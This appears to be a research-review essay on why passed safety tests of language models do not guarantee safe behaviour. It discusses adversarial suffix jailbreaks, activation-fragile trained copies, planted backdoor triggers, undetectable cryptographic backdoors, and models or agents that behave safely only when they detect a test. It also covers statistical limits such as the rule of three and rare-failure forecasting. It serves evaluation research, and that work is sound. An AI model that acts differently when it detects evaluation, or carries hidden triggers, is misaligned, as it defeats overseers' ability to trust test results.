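Newer models are probably more consistent across rewordings when the right response is clear. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, nearly always gave the same yes-or-no answer to every rephrasing of a question, whereas Llama 3.1's answers were closer to an even split. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable change in four models across its 262 checked paraphrases. The low rate of confirmed failures for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also suggests this, though both models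 already have successors.

Results for ambiguous requests are less encouraging. Uppaal and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, giving unsafe ones 0. GPT-5.4's best and worst scores across the five wordings of a request differed by 0.27 on average, but by only 0.08 when counting only safe responses. Most of the variation therefore came from switching between safe and unsafe responses.

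Size alone doesn't seem to remove sensitivity to rewording either. In three of the eight model families that Klerings and colleagues tested, the larger model was more sensitive to sentence form than the smaller one. The eight models in the single-word experiments included recent ones such as Gemma 4, but all were fairly small.

A small experiment in mid-2026 found no consistent trend across 14 models of very different ability. It applied 26 kinds of variation to seven prompts that tested honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most effects differed between models and tests. The exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which increased sycophancy, and did so more in weaker models, though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that difference. With only four runs of each variation, a yes-or-no failure rate has a standard error of up to 25 percentage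 points, so the experiment could easily have missed effects as large as most of those in the single-word study.

Comparing failure rates between these studies can't answer the question, because they used different requests, paraphrases and judges. A direct test would give old and new models the same checked paraphrases and run each one many times. It would also have to include small wording changes that *should* change the response, because otherwise a model that is insensitive to small changes would appear stable.

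## Failures found by search and failures tied to an exact trigger

Tests that reword prompts mostly sample what ordinary users might write. Someone who wants a model to fail can use a program to search for prompts that make it fail, and this search can find failures that no realistic number of random tests would reach. Other failures depend on a cue so exact that even a search can't find them.

### What suffix search found

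The best-known search of this kind looks for adversarial suffixes. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a program that repeatedly changed a suffix's tokens and kept the changes that made an agreeing response more likely. With the resulting suffixes, Vicuna gave harmful responses to 99 of 100 test requests.

Suffixes the program found on small open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers couldn't see. Success rates reached 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude.

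Until then, automated searches had mostly failed on chat models. Zou and colleagues also compared how often different search methods made Vicuna produce an exact target text. Two earlier methods never succeeded, a third succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and the new one succeeded 88 per cent of the time. All four were tested on the same model, so the earlier failures reflected weak searches rather than a stable model.

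All these models are long out of date. Measurements from 2026 still mostly use small or older models, so they don't show how the strongest current ones would fare. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, searched for 20-token suffixes against Llama 3.2 3B and got harmful responses to 4 of 25 requests. In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), suffixes found on one model succeeded between 0 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on which model received them. *SALSA* (2026) used suffixes from three open models to train a generator of new ones, then tested these on other models, including GPT-4o. It concludes that successful suffixes share a common structure and are not just separate solutions to individual requests. If so, the failures are not isolated points, even though random tests almost never find them.

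The Llama result also depends on the definition of failure. The search made the model start with an agreeing phrase on 22 of the 25 requests, but a judge found harmful compliance on only 4. The model would therefore seem far less stable if an evaluator scored only the opening words instead of the whole response.

### Which distances make a suffix a counterexample

Suppose the failure probability is 0 on a request and 1 after someone adds a suffix, and the two prompts are a distance D apart. Then L is at least 1/D. If the evaluator tolerates a failure probability of 0.1, the margin m is 0.1, so the radius m/L is at most D/10. The table applies this to a 20-token suffix, using assumed values for the two cosine distances.

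| Distance | How far the suffix moves the prompt | The most a passed test can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Token edits | 20 | 2 |
| Share of the prompt that is new, 15-token request | 57% | 5.7% |
| Share of the prompt that is new, 10,000-token prompt | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Cosine distance, if the embedding moves far | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cosine distance, if it hardly moves | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Judged meaning, if both prompts make the same request | 0 | nothing |

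Under edit distance, the suffix shows that no single L can extend a test result to prompts more than two tokens away. But the suffix is 20 tokens away from the plain request, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim that no change of up to five tokens makes the model comply with that request. The failure probability drops sharply when a few characters of a successful suffix change, so it may change most steeply close to that suffix and far from the plain request.

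If distance is the share of the prompt that is new, a suffix on a short request is a weak counterexample to smoothness because it changes most of the prompt, though the same suffix would be a strong one in a 10,000-token prompt. The continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues implies that the effect of 20 tokens on the next token must eventually fade as prompts get longer, but possibly only at lengths beyond those used in practice.

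The evaluator has to measure how far each suffix moves the prompt's embedding. A near-gibberish suffix may move it so far that the evaluator would never have treated the prompts with and without the suffix as neighbours. The failure is then very weak evidence against the smoothness assumption.

Suffixes weaken smoothness claims most when distance is measured by meaning. Adding a suffix can make a model comply with a request it had refused, even though the request still asks for the same thing and the model should still refuse. This jump is a mistake, unlike the jump between a request about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. If people judge only whether the request is the same, the distance is 0 and the allowance for wording, c, has to be 1. An evaluator can exclude suffixes by counting only rewordings that sound natural, but the claim then doesn't cover prompts written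 by attackers who use suffixes.

A claim about a model's average behaviour with ordinary customers can still be true despite these failures, because customers don't type such strings. It stops being true if enough people start using them.

### Why random tests miss what a search finds

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token suffixes. Suppose exactly one of them works. Random testing would almost certainly never find it. But if some score rose each time one more token was right, a program could try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and move on to the next position. It would find the suffix in at most 20 × 50,000 = 1 million runs.

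The signal from real models is much rougher than this, but it is often good enough. Searches on Llama 3.2 3B that reached an agreeing opening took a median of 166 steps, with a batch of changes tried at each step.

The search uses the model's token probabilities, which can show progress even when the evaluator sees only refusals. A response opening that agrees to the request can become a thousand times more likely and still be too unlikely to appear in a test. This kind of search relies on a degree of smoothness, because if the probabilities changed erratically with every edit, a small improvement would not help find the next one.

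A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless it was thorough. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked models that rate or rank texts, such as those behind search engines. Each attack tried 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, for a maximum of about 131,000 texts. With smaller budgets, the models could look more robust than they were. Tamber and colleagues also found that training a model to resist one kind of attack often failed to protect it against others, so an evaluator should not rely on the kind of search the developer trained against.

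### Two models with the same test results

Jiang and colleagues showed that two models can pass the same tests even though one is much closer to failing. They trained copies of three small open models to refuse harmful requests in normal use, but comply when the researchers added a fixed vector to the activations in a middle layer. The vector's length was 6 per cent of the activations' typical length.

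The copies did slightly better than the originals on direct harmful requests, complying with 0 to 5 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for the originals. The researchers had also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate refusals from compliant responses in the original models. It gave nearly identical scores on the copies, so it didn't distinguish them from the originals either.

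They then searched for the most damaging change to the activations, up to the same size as the fixed vector, without using the vector's direction. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | Original, worst change found | Copy, worst change found | Original, random change | Copy, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
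| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 12% | 7% |

Someone who had tried only random changes would have thought the copies at least as stable as the originals. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the image classifiers. Llama's activations at each position consist of 3,072 numbers. If the output depended on them linearly, a random change would typically have about a fiftieth (1/√3072) of the effect of the worst change of the same length.

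A developer who inferred from the test results that the copies were smooth would have been wrong.

There is reason for caution, though, because the tests that the copies passed were small. On 15 prompts that disguised a harmful request in a simple way, the Llama copy complied with 5 and the original with none. Jiang and colleagues treat this as chance because the difference went the other way for Gemma. But an evaluator with only the Llama results would have had good reason to run more such prompts, and might have found the difference without using the activations.

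The other reason is that users can change only the prompt, and most changes to activations don't correspond to any prompt. A model could be fragile to changes in its activations and still be safe against everything a user can type. The suffix search on Llama weakens this objection, because it succeeded on 13 of 25 requests to the copy, compared with 4 for the original. Some of the internal fragility could therefore be reached through text. Jiang and colleagues tried this on only one of the three models and do not claim that prompting alone is enough to exploit such models.

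### Triggers that give a search nothing to follow

A *backdoor* is a planted rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. If a nearly correct trigger has no effect, a search has no partial success to build on. A trigger made of a specific sequence of five tokens is one of about 3 × 10^23 possible sequences, so a trillion random tries would have almost no chance of finding it.

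Ordinary training methods can produce a very narrow trigger. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to produce the label "refuse" under a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated, and "comply" under one stating that it was in use. With the exact system prompts from training, the model produced the right label for every new request.

Santos-Grueiro then reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning. The model produced the right label in only 459 of 2,880 trials (15.9 per cent) and no valid label in two thirds of them. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were "refuse", whichever situation the system prompt described. The model was therefore not choosing at random, even though 47.8 per cent of its valid labels were right, about the rate guessing would give.

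The "comply" behaviour occurred only once in 1,440 trials with system prompts that meant the same as the trigger but were worded differently. An evaluator who guessed the trigger's meaning but not its wording would probably have missed it. The model only produced labels, so the experiment shows that its behaviour can switch but does not demonstrate harm. Training on many wordings of each cue would probably produce a broader trigger that is easier to find.

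A trained trigger may still leave traces inside the network. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple probes detected language models that had planted backdoors. But if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no detection method can work in every case.

### Backdoors that no efficient test reveals

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

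Their first construction uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The company adds a procedure to the classifier that checks whether the minor details of each application form a valid signature of everything else in it. If they do, the procedure overrides the classifier and approves the loan. Otherwise the classifier works as normal.

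The company can sign any application, so every application has an approved version close to it. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree, even by reading the code. Seeing altered applications doesn't help them make new ones either.

This is close to the worst case for an argument from smoothness. The original classifier might have a small Lipschitz constant, while the altered one is extremely steep near every input, yet every efficient test gives the same results on both. Searching for the trigger fails too, because an almost valid signature doesn't change the classifier's output.

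But someone who reads the code may notice the checking procedure. The second construction removes this weakness for some very simple networks, in which the single hidden layer has random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The company runs the standard training method on the right data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that have a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the classifier's decision. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting network from one built with truly random numbers, even given all the weights and training data.

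Both constructions are for classifiers, not chat models. The signature method needs only an input with room for a signature, so it should also work on a system that answers prompts. The method that hides the backdoor in the weights is much further from current practice, because developers train all the layers of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

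Randomised smoothing offers partial protection. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can design a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still stand

These results depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and AI systems made progress on several such problems in 2026. The signature construction needs *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography relies on them.

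In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said that the US government's standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. A backdoor that uses a weak signature scheme might be discoverable, but the theorem still holds because it requires only one secure scheme.

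One version of the construction that hides the backdoor in the weights relies on the assumption that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks on lattices without that structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues rely on arbitrary lattices. The assessment also mentions faster attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, whereas detecting the backdoor efficiently would require an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power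 of the problem's size.

Another version relies on how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a random network (the planted clique problem). No one seems to have found an efficient solution.

### When a model can tell tests from use

Besides a secret string, the trigger could be any feature that differs between tests and real use, such as the prompt format or a system prompt that appears only in evaluations. Santos-Grueiro argues that a model that responds to such a feature may pass every test and still fail in use.

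If two models give the same distribution of responses to every prompt in an evaluation but behave differently elsewhere, the evaluation will produce the same distribution of results for both. No rule for interpreting those results can tell the models apart, however many times the evaluation is repeated.

The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists, so it is not evidence that any particular model behaves this way. It also doesn't require the model to recognise tests, and would apply equally to a model that fails on a single untested prompt for no particular reason. Recognition matters because a model that responds to signs of a test could fail on half of all real prompts, whereas a model with one isolated failure will rarely cause harm.

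Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava whether or not the guardrails are present, while another takes a dangerous short cut whenever they are missing. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

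There is a limit to how large this gap can be. Suppose we show an ideal observer everything the model sees and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, with each equally likely. If the observer can be right with probability at most q, the model's average failure rates in tests and in use can differ by at most

2q − 1.

In the lava example, an observer who sees no guardrails knows that the run is from real use, and one who sees guardrails should guess that it is a test, which is right two times in three. That makes q 75 per cent and the limit 50 percentage points, just above the gap in the simulation. Santos-Grueiro uses information theory to derive a similar limit, which is about 66 points in this example.

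The limit on how much the failure rate can rise from tests to use doesn't depend on smoothness. If the best possible classifier could correctly label prompts as test or real only 55 per cent of the time, a failure rate of 1 per cent in tests could rise to at most 11 per cent in use. But an evaluator can only try particular classifiers, and the limit depends on the best possible one. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is at least 80 percentage points and therefore nearly useless. If it does badly, a better one might still succeed, so the evaluator can't conclude that the limit is small.

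The limit also applies only to averages. A trigger that appears in one in a million real prompts hardly helps the observer on average, even if the model fails every time it appears.

The model in the Llama experiment switched its behaviour perfectly because it was trained to, so the result isn't evidence of how often ordinary models respond to signs of a test. That has to be measured separately. Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies in which models adapted their behaviour to assessments.

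### What ordinary training produces

A developer could reasonably reply that the worst examples are artificial. Someone trained the Llama model to switch, Jiang and colleagues trained their copies to be fragile, and nobody would expect a signature checker to appear in a network by accident. These examples prove that passing tests doesn't imply smoothness, but not that smoothness is rare among models whose developers were trying to make them safe.

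Jiang and colleagues looked for the same fragility in four released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to refuse harmful requests. Under the most damaging activation changes they found, three of the models complied with at most 2 per cent of 60 harmful requests. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 7B, complied with 23 per cent, but it also complied with 15 per cent under random changes, and the difference could be chance. In another test, when they pushed its activations in a direction associated with harmless requests, it complied with 16 of the 60 requests, against 8 for a random direction. That difference is unlikely to be chance. All these rates are much lower than the 54 to 86 per cent for the artificial copies. Four models are too few to establish what is typical, and all four are old.

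The reply doesn't work for suffixes, because nobody built Vicuna or the original Llama 3.2 3B to fail on them. Worst-case smoothness over changes of about 20 tokens did not hold in ordinary chat models, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that it holds now.

Ordinary training can also create cues by accident. In an experiment by Klerings and colleagues, for example, a model trained to refuse harmful commands complied with most of the same requests in conditional form. If all the test prompts are commands, their grammatical form separates tests from use as well as any secret signal would. Santos-Grueiro points out that accidental and strategic dependence on a cue look the same in test results. Accidental cues may be easier to find, though. They are often broad features of the training data, such as sentence form, so an evaluator who varies the tests has a good chance of finding them. Someone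 who plants a trigger can make it as narrow as they like.

Ruling out a planted trigger therefore requires evidence about how the model was trained and who trained it. Even a complete training record may not be enough if the trainer is untrustworthy. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, the company uses the right data and procedure, so the bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

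## What can be claimed without assuming smoothness

Without a proven Lipschitz constant, a passed test guarantees nothing about any particular untested prompt. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that what a limited number of tests can still establish depends on whether the claim covers every task in a family or only an average over a distribution.

### A block of errors that tests miss

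Suppose a developer claims that a program correctly adds any two whole numbers below 2^20 (about a million). There are 2^40 such pairs, about 1.1 trillion. An evaluator can test the program on any pairs they like but can't look inside it.

In the proof by Wu and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the program is perfect or is wrong only on one unbroken block of inputs, placed at random in the list of all 2^40 inputs. If the block contains W inputs and the evaluator runs T tests, the chance that any test lands in the block is at most about T × W / 2^40. For a million tests and a block of 274,877 inputs, this bound is 25 per cent. So a program with 274,877 errors passes every test at least three times in four. The evaluator then sees the same clean record as for a perfect program, and no single estimate of the number of errors can be close to both 0 and 274,877.

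Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. Every result before the first failure is a pass, so until then the evaluator runs the same tests they would have run on a perfect program.

In general, if inputs have n bits, no evaluator can reliably estimate the number of failures to within M from T tests when

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

Assuming that the program is small barely helps. A program can hide a block with only two comparisons, one with the block's first input and one with its last, so even a short program can do it. The theorem holds even if the evaluator runs more tests than there are bits in the program's full description.

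The theorem concerns what an evaluator can rule out and doesn't describe what trained models are like. It covers circuits of logic gates, and Wu and colleagues expect similar results for transformers but don't prove them. Still, a large language model could surely carry out two comparisons, and researchers have trained models to switch behaviour on narrow triggers.

Some kinds of program are much easier to test. A *parity function* reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions of its input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, 20 random tests will miss a wrong one about once in a million tries. A small Lipschitz constant would help in a similar way if the evaluator could prove that the program had one.

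### The rule of three

Average-case claims need no assumption about the model. Suppose an evaluator draws prompts independently from a stated distribution and runs each one once. Every run then has the same probability of failing, r, the average of the per-prompt failure probability p over the distribution. This holds whether the model has a slight risk of failing on every prompt or is certain to fail on a few.

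As with repeated runs of one prompt, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when the failure rate r is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a failure rate of 3/n would produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. After n runs without a failure, the evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If none of 3,000 prompts produces a failure, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

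People who monitor the safety of medicines use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and safety monitors also apply it to subgroups. An evaluator should apply it to subgroups of prompts. If only 150 of the 3,000 prompts were about medicines, the limit for that topic is 2 per cent.

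A limit of 1 in 1,000 may sound reassuring, but it still allows 10,000 failures in 10 million uses.

| Clean random tests | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To bring the upper limit on the expected number of failures down to one, a developer needs three times as many failure-free tests as there will be uses. A developer can still make a claim after one test fails, since one failure in 3,000 runs only raises the limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

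The prompts have to be separate draws. Running 300 prompts ten times each also makes 3,000 runs, but if some prompts always fail, only the number of different prompts counts, and the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100. Filling in 30 templates a hundred times each may give an even weaker limit. A developer who retrains the model after a failure also needs a fresh sample, because the model may have learned to pass the old prompts.

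Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how quickly a clean record becomes less informative as failures get rarer, using AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. After 520 clean results, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent. If the two candidate rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to 44 per cent.

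### One sample for several groups of users

A developer may want a separate failure rate for each of ten products. Wu and colleagues prove that if the products' prompts have nothing in common, no method does much better than testing each product separately, which takes about ten times as many tests as testing one. One sample can be used to estimate all ten rates if the prompts overlap.

The evaluator draws prompts from a single distribution q. To estimate the rate for one product, they weight each result by the ratio of the prompt's probability in that product to its probability in q. The weighted average is unbiased for any model, but large weights make it noisy. The number of tests needed therefore depends on how far the products' distributions are from q.

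Wu and colleagues measure this with the *χ²-radius*, V. If product i has the distribution pᵢ, take the average of (pᵢ/q − 1)² over prompts from q, and find the largest such average among the products. V is the smallest that any choice of q can make this number. It is 0 if all the products receive the same prompts, and 9 if ten products share none. The number of tests that is enough to estimate all m failure rates to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of getting any of them wrong, is proportional to

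(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

Suppose each of ten products gets 90 per cent of its prompts from a common pool and 10 per cent from a topic of its own. The best q takes 74 per cent of the tests from the pool and 2.6 per cent from each topic. V is then 0.48, so making all ten estimates takes about 1.5 times as many tests as making one, apart from the slowly growing logarithm.

To calculate the weights, the evaluator has to know how common each kind of prompt is in each product. The method also takes many tests when failures are rare. With ε at 0.001, 1/ε² is a million, whereas the rule of three required only 3,000 tests to put the rate below 0.001. The general formula requires more because it also has to cover models that fail half the time, whose measured rates vary far more.

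### When use differs from the tests

A measured failure rate applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. If 2 per cent of real prompts are of a kind missing from the test distribution, and the model always fails on them, the failure rate in use is at least 2 per cent. That is 20 times the upper limit of 0.1 per cent obtained from 3,000 tests without a failure. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is t, the failure rate in use can exceed the rate on the test distribution by as much as t.

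One way to keep t small is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the response for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, much as Chan had proposed.

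Across three releases, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but occurred at a rate of 35.2.

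The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good evidence that one model's traffic is a fair sample of the next model's, at least for the traffic Williams and colleagues studied. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, among others.

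Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell tests from use. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 per cent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, and wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model can separate the two that well, its failure rates in tests and in use could differ by more than 90 percentage points. GPT-5.2 flagged a share of the simulated conversations that was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

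Sampling real traffic will still probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Finding new kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, because someone has to notice them. With about 700,000 responses, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 230,000 on the rate of a failure that never appeared. Williams and colleagues claimed only that no new kind was more common than about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their audit would catch a new kind once it had appeared ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

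An average over ordinary traffic doesn't cover people who are looking for failures, some of whom can find one just by repeating a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of them.

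An evaluator can make an average-case claim about a particular attack. If a search program with a fixed budget fails on all of 300 randomly drawn requests, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on such requests is below 1 per cent. This bound doesn't apply to a different program. Kaur adds that a failed attack is strong evidence of safety only if the attack would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model and failed on a safe one. If it works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one failed attempt provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure provide for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. These percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to find the real ones.

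### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the tests

The rule of three uses only whether each response failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by estimating the prompt's failure probability, which can be above zero even if no sampled response fails. They then forecast the highest failure probability among a much larger number of prompts:

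1. Estimate p for every test prompt and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share of the test prompts score at least as high as each.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

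*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts this straight line for a broad class of distributions. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have a failure probability of at least 10^−6, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. Then −log p has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.002, for the worst 1 in 10,000, and 10^−1.78, or 0.017, for the worst 1 in 100,000. An evaluator who had seen no failures in 1,000 tests would expect the next 100,000 prompts to include one that fails about 1 time in 60.

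Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 72 per cent of the time across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28 per cent outside that range must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but lower than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer at all.

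This method relies on an assumption other than smoothness. Its forecast depends on how many prompts have each failure probability, not on which prompts they are. If the failure probabilities were shuffled at random among all the prompts, the forecast would be just as accurate, even though similar prompts would no longer behave alike and the Lipschitz constant could rise to its maximum. However, the method can't predict which prompt will fail.

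Angell and colleagues found evidence that forecasts can work where smoothness fails. They had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's failure probability was about 1 in 8 million on the original and 0.28 on the worst rewording. Yet they could use the failure probabilities of a random 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70 per cent well. This was an easy test, because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and contained rewordings of the same requests.

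They also found a way to estimate the failure probabilities from fewer responses. They added a vector to a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each response by how much more or less likely it was under the original model. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's weights.

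The forecast can be badly wrong if the test set lacks the riskiest kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind that makes up 1 in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The test's ten highest scores would all come from other kinds of prompt. An exact trigger would cause the same problem, since prompts without it can all have very low scores.

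Their results suggest that real prompts often break the assumption. They took user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, with up to 32 billion parameters. They propose training models to make the forecast accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

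In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event without extrapolating, by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. For example, if 10 per cent of prompts get a response above some length, and 10 per cent of those get one above a greater length, then 1 per cent of all prompts get a response above the greater length. At each stage, the method makes small random changes to the worst prompts so far and keeps those that stay above the current threshold. With as few as 200 runs, it estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. In principle, the result doesn't depend on smoothness, but the search works much better if small changes usually preserve the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts artificially and warn that the probabilities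 are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### Three sentences for an evaluation report

An average-case claim should name the distribution, the number of tests and the judge:

> Our judge found no harmful responses to 3,000 prompts drawn at random from June's customer messages, so we are 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such messages.

The developer has to test again when customers start using the model differently.

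A certified claim covers edits that nobody tried, but it has to list the prompts and say what kind of edit the proof allows:

> For each of the 200 requests in the appendix, replacing any five tokens cannot change our voting system's verdict from "refuse" to "comply", unless we overestimated how many tokens can be replaced without causing that change. The chance that we did is 0.1 per cent per request.

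The third sentence is an unsupported worst-case claim:

> Our model passed all 3,000 tests, which shows that it will not help anyone make a nerve agent, however they phrase the request.

No number of passed tests justifies the words "however they phrase the request" unless the tests include every phrasing or the developer can prove a small enough Lipschitz constant. The developer could instead write that the model refused all 3,000 test requests and explain how they chose those requests.
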